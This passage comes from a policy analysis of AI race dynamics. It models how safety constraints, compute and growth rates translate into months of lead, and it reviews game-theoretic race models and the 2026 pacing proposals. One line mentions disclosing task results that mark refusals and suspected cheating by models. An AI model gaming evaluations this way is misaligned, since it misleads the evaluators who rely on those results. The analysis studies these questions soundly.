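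This range is still too narrow because it treats the 8 months as exact. An error of 2 months either way would widen it to between −3.1 and +3.3. The choice of benchmarks could matter even more, since it changed DeepSeek V4's lag by six months.

The other two questions have different answers, even with the same figures. For a customer, A is 8 months behind. If A dropped its data rule, it would still be 6.6 to 8 months behind, and would see no benefit until it had trained a new model. If it also dropped the extra testing, it would be 4.6 to 7 months behind. Most of the gap would remain because B would still have three times A's compute.

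### How the growth rate changes the answer

The result in this example depends heavily on the tenfold growth rate. Faster growth reduces the number of months attributed to compute and the data rule, but not the release delay.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Explained by compute | Explained by the data rule | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12.0 | 0 to 2.9 | −8.9 to −5.0 |
| 5-fold | 8.2 | 0 to 2.0 | −4.1 to −1.2 |
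| 10-fold | 5.7 | 0 to 1.4 | −1.1 to +1.3 |
| 20-fold | 4.4 | 0 to 1.1 | +0.5 to +2.6 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 0 to 0.8 | +1.8 to +3.6 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 | 0 to 0.7 | +2.5 to +4.1 |

If growth is slower than about 6.6-fold a year, A has the stronger methods. If it is faster than about 15-fold, B does. Between those rates, we can't tell from the data which developer's methods are stronger.

Published estimates cover almost the whole table. The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of raw training compute multiplied by the rate of software progress (better algorithms and data). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that raw compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For software, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two central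 figures gives fiftyfold growth a year, which would favour B. But according to the same article, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If raw compute did not grow at all, effective compute would grow tenfold a year from software alone.

Other estimates of software progress differ as widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it measures how fast the minimum compute used to reach a given capability level falls, even if other models may have reached that level already. That rate is more appropriate for a developer that is catching up than for one at the frontier.

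The *Rosetta Stone* paper provides a check that treats hardware and software together. Its capability score rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and the frontier score rises by 0.55 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(0.55/k) a year. The paper estimates k at 0.12 to 0.20 for three families of Llama models, which gives yearly growth between 16-fold and 98-fold. On these figures B would have the stronger methods, but three model families from one company are weak evidence.

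An analyst should therefore print a table like this one instead of choosing a single rate. The growth rate should come from the same period as the gap.

### When costs cannot be added

Adding the months for each constraint is equivalent to multiplying their compute multipliers, and it is correct only if the constraints act independently. If they do, two rules with multipliers of 1.1 and 1.2 have a joint multiplier of 1.32. But a filter for opt-outs and a filter for licences remove many of the same pages, so their joint multiplier might be little higher than that of the stricter filter alone. Rules can also have a larger effect together than their separate multipliers imply, as in the earlier example of books and news. Because the combined effect can be smaller or larger than the sum, the only safe way to measure it is an experiment that applies all the rules at once.

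A constraint that raises the loss floor causes a different problem, because its multiplier grows with scale. At tenfold yearly growth, a thousandfold increase in compute would turn the one-month delay in the earlier illustration into two months. If all the experiments used small models, the upper end of the range should be higher than any value measured in them.

Developers also rebuild their recipes around a constraint. Microsoft, for example, built its post-training around solutions from its own earlier models. Adding a rival's solutions to this recipe might produce only a small gain, while a recipe designed for distillation from the start might gain much more, so the experiment could understate the constraint's effect. An experiment could overstate the effect if a developer adds a new rule to a recipe tuned without it, because the results may be poor at first and improve as engineers adapt.

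Even compute and skill overlap, because some ideas help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. So B's threefold advantage in the worked example might be worth more than 5.7 months.

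### Does adjustment excuse weak models?

One objection to adjustment is that customers and governments have to deal with the models that exist, and explaining why a model fails to repair a program doesn't get the program repaired. Adjustment also lets a developer make itself look better than it is. If A made up a multiplier of up to 2 for its data rule, the rule could explain as much as 3.6 months, and the remainder could be as low as −3.3 months. A could then say that its researchers might well be better than B's.

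The objection is a good reason never to publish an adjusted figure alone, but a weaker one for not adjusting at all. People explain gaps anyway, and without a calculation they tend to credit whichever cause they already favour. Adjustment can also make a constrained developer look worse. If A had been the developer with three times the compute and an 8-month lead, the same calculation would have cut that lead by 5.7 months.

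A comparison should give the raw gap first, then each adjustment with its evidence, so that readers can reject one adjustment and keep the rest. Vals AI does something similar on a smaller scale. For Fable 5.1, it published an overall score of 67.87% with fallback answers included and 66.85% with those tasks counted as failures. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI reported capabilities and safeguards in separate chapters, which keeps a model's refusals from obscuring its abilities.

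### Which disclosures would help most

Disclosing training compute would help most. In the worked example, the compute ratio was exactly 3. If outsiders knew only that it was between 2 and 4.5, compute would explain anywhere from 3.6 to 7.8 months, a wider range than the data rule and the release delay produce together. A developer could help even more by publishing the compute and scores of several of its own models, tested in the same way. Those figures would show how fast its effective compute was growing, so outsiders wouldn't need to use an industry-wide rate.

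The next most useful evidence would be ablations of each constraint at two or more model sizes, plus one run that applies all the constraints together. After that, the most useful facts are the date a model was finished, the date staff began using it, and task-by-task results that mark refusals, fallbacks and suspected cheating, all of which are easy to provide.

Some of this is commercially sensitive, but a developer could show it to an outside evaluator who publishes only a ratio or a range. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). However, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

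## Whether accounts of an AI race misread the gaps

Opponents of limits on AI developers often argue that whoever holds back will lose the race to someone who doesn't. Whether that is true depends on how much delay a limit causes and whether the existing lead is large enough to absorb it. They seldom give a figure for either, but the measurements in earlier sections allow a rough check.

### Three claims about the race

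The most common claim is that restraint lets less careful rivals take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may be first to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the claim, summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will". Mills (2026) quotes President Trump's version, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

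This claim assumes that careful development takes enough extra time to change who comes first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing towards human-level AI, and it includes an alignment tax of this kind because safety testing slows a developer down. In the model, rivals who see coming second as infinitely bad drop their safeguards. They would drop even a safeguard that took an afternoon, so this version of the argument doesn't depend on how large the tax is.

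The second claim, about copyright, comes from OpenAI, which told the US government in March 2025 that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost the fair use exception. For that to be right, text used without permission would have to add more capability than the whole American lead.

People who want to slow AI development make the third claim, that the leader can spend the time its lead provides on safety. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers what would happen if the United States "burned some of its lead" this way. The claim assumes that the safety work can be finished before the lead runs out and that the leader knows how long its lead is.

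### How expensive a limit would have to be

Turned round, the earlier conversion from compute to months gives the multiplier M that would use up a lead of L months if effective compute grows g-fold a year:

M = g^(L/12)

| Lead | Multiplier that erases it, at 3-fold growth | At 10-fold growth | At 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 | 18.8 |

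Most safeguards with published overheads fall well short of these figures. The kind of monitoring OpenAI described would have a multiplier of about 1.17 if it applied to all training. Anthropic's newest classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve a model, and filtering out dangerous biology took less than 1% of training compute. None of these alone would erase even a four-month lead, but several together might, since five independent limits with a multiplier of 1.17 each would have a joint multiplier of 2.2.

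The copyright claim is harder to judge because "losing fair use" could mean different things. If developers only had to respect opt-outs, the experiments suggest they would lose almost nothing in general ability and a little in subjects such as medicine. If they could use only openly licensed text, small models would lose a few points, but a frontier developer could run out of text and lose far more. If they could buy licences, this would cost them money rather than capability. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books equals about 0.5% of the $285.9 billion of US private AI investment in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. OpenAI's warning is plausible only if developers are limited to openly licensed text or rights holders refuse to sell, and nobody has trained a frontier model under those conditions.

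### How far apart American and Chinese models are

The US lead over China is uncertain. Stanford's report concluded that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the research service Bloomberg Intelligence, reported a larger gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gave a smaller one in October.

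| Estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months |

The percentages don't form a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the twelve months before June, which include the month when Stanford found a gap of 2.7%. A percentage gap in scores also shrinks as models approach the top of a benchmark, whether or not the follower is fewer months behind.

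The choice of tests matters as much here as in comparisons between companies. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, its July 2026 model. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By number of wins, a Chinese model was ahead of OpenAI's best model and behind Anthropic's, on tests that Moonshot had selected.

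Most of the recent estimates put the lead at four to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could reach nine months and names three pressures on Chinese developers: export controls, still-maturing chip technology, and a crackdown on distillation.

### What causes the gap

Compute is the obvious explanation for the American lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Bloomberg Intelligence says American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to raise performance, while Chinese developers work more efficiently and may give up some performance.

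Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of whether American restraint has narrowed the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 three months later. Kimi was about 6.6 months behind, counting those three months and the time needed to close the five-point gap at the frontier's pace of 16.6 points a year. But GPT-5 had used about 16 times as much training compute, which should have given it a 14-month lead if compute grows tenfold a year.

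The limits that OpenAI accepted and Moonshot didn't could explain the whole shortfall only if their joint multiplier were about 4.4, or 1.8 at fiftyfold growth. The first figure is far above anything researchers have measured for ordinary safeguards, and the second is still high. Better training methods, ideas that spread from American research, and distillation are more likely to explain most of the shortfall, though distillation's share is disputed. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the test can't rule out a smaller contribution from the limits.

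The test does show a common mistake in race arguments, which is to treat a narrow lead as evidence that restraint greatly reduces capability. The lead could be just as narrow because followers have become good at using what the leaders discover.

### The first race model

Economists and philosophers have modelled how giving up capability for safety should affect a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The enmity e between teams ranges from 0, if they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

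Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, which is a tenth of the range in capability if μ is 10 and twice the range if μ is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

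The next table applies their formulas to two teams with maximum enmity.

| Cost of full safety, as a share of the capability range | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

The race is far less dangerous when safety precautions reduce capability only slightly, even if the teams are bitter enemies. Some risk remains when capabilities are public, because two teams are occasionally almost level and the leader's advantage is then too small to give any up for safety.

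In the public case, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This formalizes the idea of using a lead to take precautions. At maximum enmity, a leader four months ahead takes full precautions if they would delay it by four months or less. If they would delay it by sixteen months, it takes a quarter of them, and the risk of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that the same lead allows, up to the maximum.

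The model is very simple. Each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do, finishing second brings no reward of its own, and each unit of safety sets a team back by the same amount.

### Competition between companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety, so more safety means less speed. In their model, adding firms increases both total speed and the risk of catastrophe, because each firm shifts resources away from safety.

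When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Suppose winning is worth 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and its probability is 40%. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built the technology. But a firm that lets a rival win expects −0.4 × 20 = −8, so it would still rather be first.

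In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that when there are few competitors, firms can use extra resources to increase safety as well as speed. It also reports that a credible commitment to go slowly should make rivals slow down too, the opposite of the first race claim's prediction.

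Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a less hopeful answer on that point in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. For illustration, Gan uses numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe.

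| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all labs, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

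The differences come from how much each lab requires risk to fall in return for a month of delay. Under a common rule, labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, mostly because it could lose the prize by waiting. But Gan set the importance of the prize so that racing labs would choose 50%, so the model can't prove that fear of losing drives real companies.

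Safety rules that don't limit speed achieve only part of what they could. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would raise their research share to 75% by taking compute from customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, still far above the level under a common speed limit. Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule. Whether a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize, and in Gan's baseline the prize is exactly at the threshold between the two.

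### Who pays for safety compute

A developer can increase safety research without delaying its models by taking the compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks when this is better than taking it from capability research. Gan considers a single lab that, at full speed, gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. A regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and keeping any delay to at most 12 months.

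Taking compute from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but the research finishes later. If the research chips can then serve customers, each month of delay deprives customers of a large increase in service. Gan finds that it is better to take compute only from customers if they will get more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff, and to take some from research as well if they will get less. They would get 95% if all the freed chips could serve them, and 45% if none could.

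The threshold depends partly on how much compute research already uses. When that share is large, research is a better source of compute because losing a little causes less delay. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. At that level, research should give up some compute even if customers could use every freed chip.

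In the baseline, the safety effort is concentrated early, and customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff. The effort cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Every capability still arrives on its original date. A serious safety effort could therefore lead to stricter usage limits or higher prices without creating a capability gap, so a small gap doesn't prove that a developer's safety work required little sacrifice.

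### When restraint can last

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the best model is ahead of it. Let a be the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at full speed. Starting level with safety, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if the effective yearly hazard of racing is at least

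(1 − g) × a

If a is 10% and safety advances half as fast as the firms could, the hazard has to reach 5% per year. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' potential speed, a hazard of 1% per year is enough, because restraint then delays little profit.

A joint interest doesn't guarantee that either firm will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low and is no longer stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does.

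Hidden models make restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Armstrong and colleagues concluded instead that more information makes restraint harder, because the teams in their model can't react to what they learn. Companies do react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, and it implies that disclosing unreleased models is more valuable.

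Competition can also slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience.

### A safeguard and a pause

A safeguard with a constant compute multiplier delays a developer by a fixed amount of time, while slower development puts it further behind every month. Race arguments often treat safeguards and pauses as the same thing. This table assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that a rival continues at full speed.

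| Policy | Behind after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard with a multiplier of 1.22 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Development at 80% of full speed | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |
| Complete halt | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

Similarly, under Gan's equations, doubling a lab's safety share from 5% to 10% entirely at the expense of capability research would lengthen the 18-month takeoff by about 0.6 months, while the common rule on speed would lengthen it by 51 months. The finding that safeguards reduce measured capability only slightly is therefore no evidence that a long pause would also reduce it only slightly.

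A six-month lead doesn't necessarily last six months if the leader pauses. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. As the follower closes the gap, it has less to copy, and it takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. How long a lead lasts during a pause therefore depends heavily on the follower's compute.

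A joint pause has a time limit. Both countries keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret restart would reach the frontier. In Gan's example, two years of pause cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to under 6. A voluntary agreement in that example holds for about 19 months, or about 32 if the cost of monitoring is halved. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which would need much cheaper monitoring or other help to last.

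### The proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability research so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

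The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model suggests that the accord won't slow the race, since each company gains as much from speed as before. OpenAI's later proposal for common limits, with perplexity as one measure, would address capability directly.

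Developers have a financial incentive to move fast. Mills reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will be spent on AI growth over five years, which developers can recover only by outpacing competitors. Trump has also said he won't slow AI down.

### Whether America can afford to slow down

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks what it would do to American security. Pacing here means running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its compute, while companies keep selling AI.

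The main argument is that the American lead is several years in compute but a few months in research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5 and matches Gan's assumption. At equal capability, an American developer could then match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own compute and spend some of the rest on safety and security.

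Compute left over from research could also run AI workers. If the United States had nine times China's compute and China put half of its own into research, the United States could match that amount and have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17 times as much left as China for other uses. If three American companies each matched the whole Chinese research effort, the ratio would be 15.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and steadier work might have avoided some of that delay. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model or copy its methods.

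One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies stay separate. If four equal Chinese developers merged, they would have 14% more compute than the leading American developer and, by the square-root rule, do research about 7% faster. Pooling could cancel the advantage the argument depends on, unless American companies pooled too.

Export controls might also fail. If the national ratio fell from nine to three and each developer's advantage shrank in proportion, American research would be only 8% faster at full effort, leaving almost no room for pacing. The case for slowing down depends on keeping the controls effective, which many supporters of racing also favour.

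The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Matching a rival's speed requires knowing that speed, and current estimates of the gap disagree widely. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also points out that governments can track chips more easily than new algorithms, and that better algorithms make any compute outside an agreement more powerful. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, favours building the ability to slow down but worries that careless restraint would cede ground to authoritarian governments.

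GPT-5 used sixteen times as much training compute as Kimi but led it by less than seven months, so a compute advantage may matter less than Parrack supposes while ideas and outputs spread freely. Better security would help limit that spread, but it would take time to put in place.

Parrack's case is persuasive for modest pacing under effective export controls. It gives much less support to a complete halt, during which the compute advantage would produce no research.

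### What the race view gets right

Small losses of capability can matter when leads are short. In Gan's model of competing labs, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The table shows a lab's chance of winning when it falls behind two rivals that are level with each other, first with that multiplier and then in a contest ten times as sensitive to timing.

| Delay | Gan's contest | Contest ten times as sensitive |
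|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 0.6 months | 32% | 24% |
| 3 months | 29% | 5% |
| 12 months | 17% | Under 0.01% |

A safeguard that delays a model by a few weeks hardly changes who wins if customers can easily switch to a later model, but the delay matters a lot if being first decides the race. The argument for worrying about such a delay is stronger between leading American companies, whose models can be weeks apart, than between the United States and China.

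A month may also matter more later in the takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes 15 months and the second half only 3, so a one-month delay near the end leaves a lab about five times as far behind in capability as one near the start. Caution also matters most in those last 3 months, which carry three-quarters of the danger. Rules that slow only the leader late in the takeoff can even raise worldwide risk, because a follower with a very capable but less safe model may catch up.

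The burden of safeguards could also grow, and today's measurements can't rule this out. Monitoring thousands of agents takes more work than filtering a chatbot's answers, and a convincing safety test may take longer for a stronger model. If a developer's joint multiplier rose from 1.22 to 1.5 and then to 2, its delay at tenfold growth would rise from 1 month to 2.1 and then 3.6.

Finally, belief in a race changes conduct even when the belief is wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. In that model, at maximum enmity, a leader that has a four-month lead and needs all of it for precautions would take only a quarter of them if it thought its lead was one month.

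Such a leader would often gain little by cutting safeguards. At tenfold annual growth, dropping a safeguard with a multiplier of 1.01 would save it about a day and a half.
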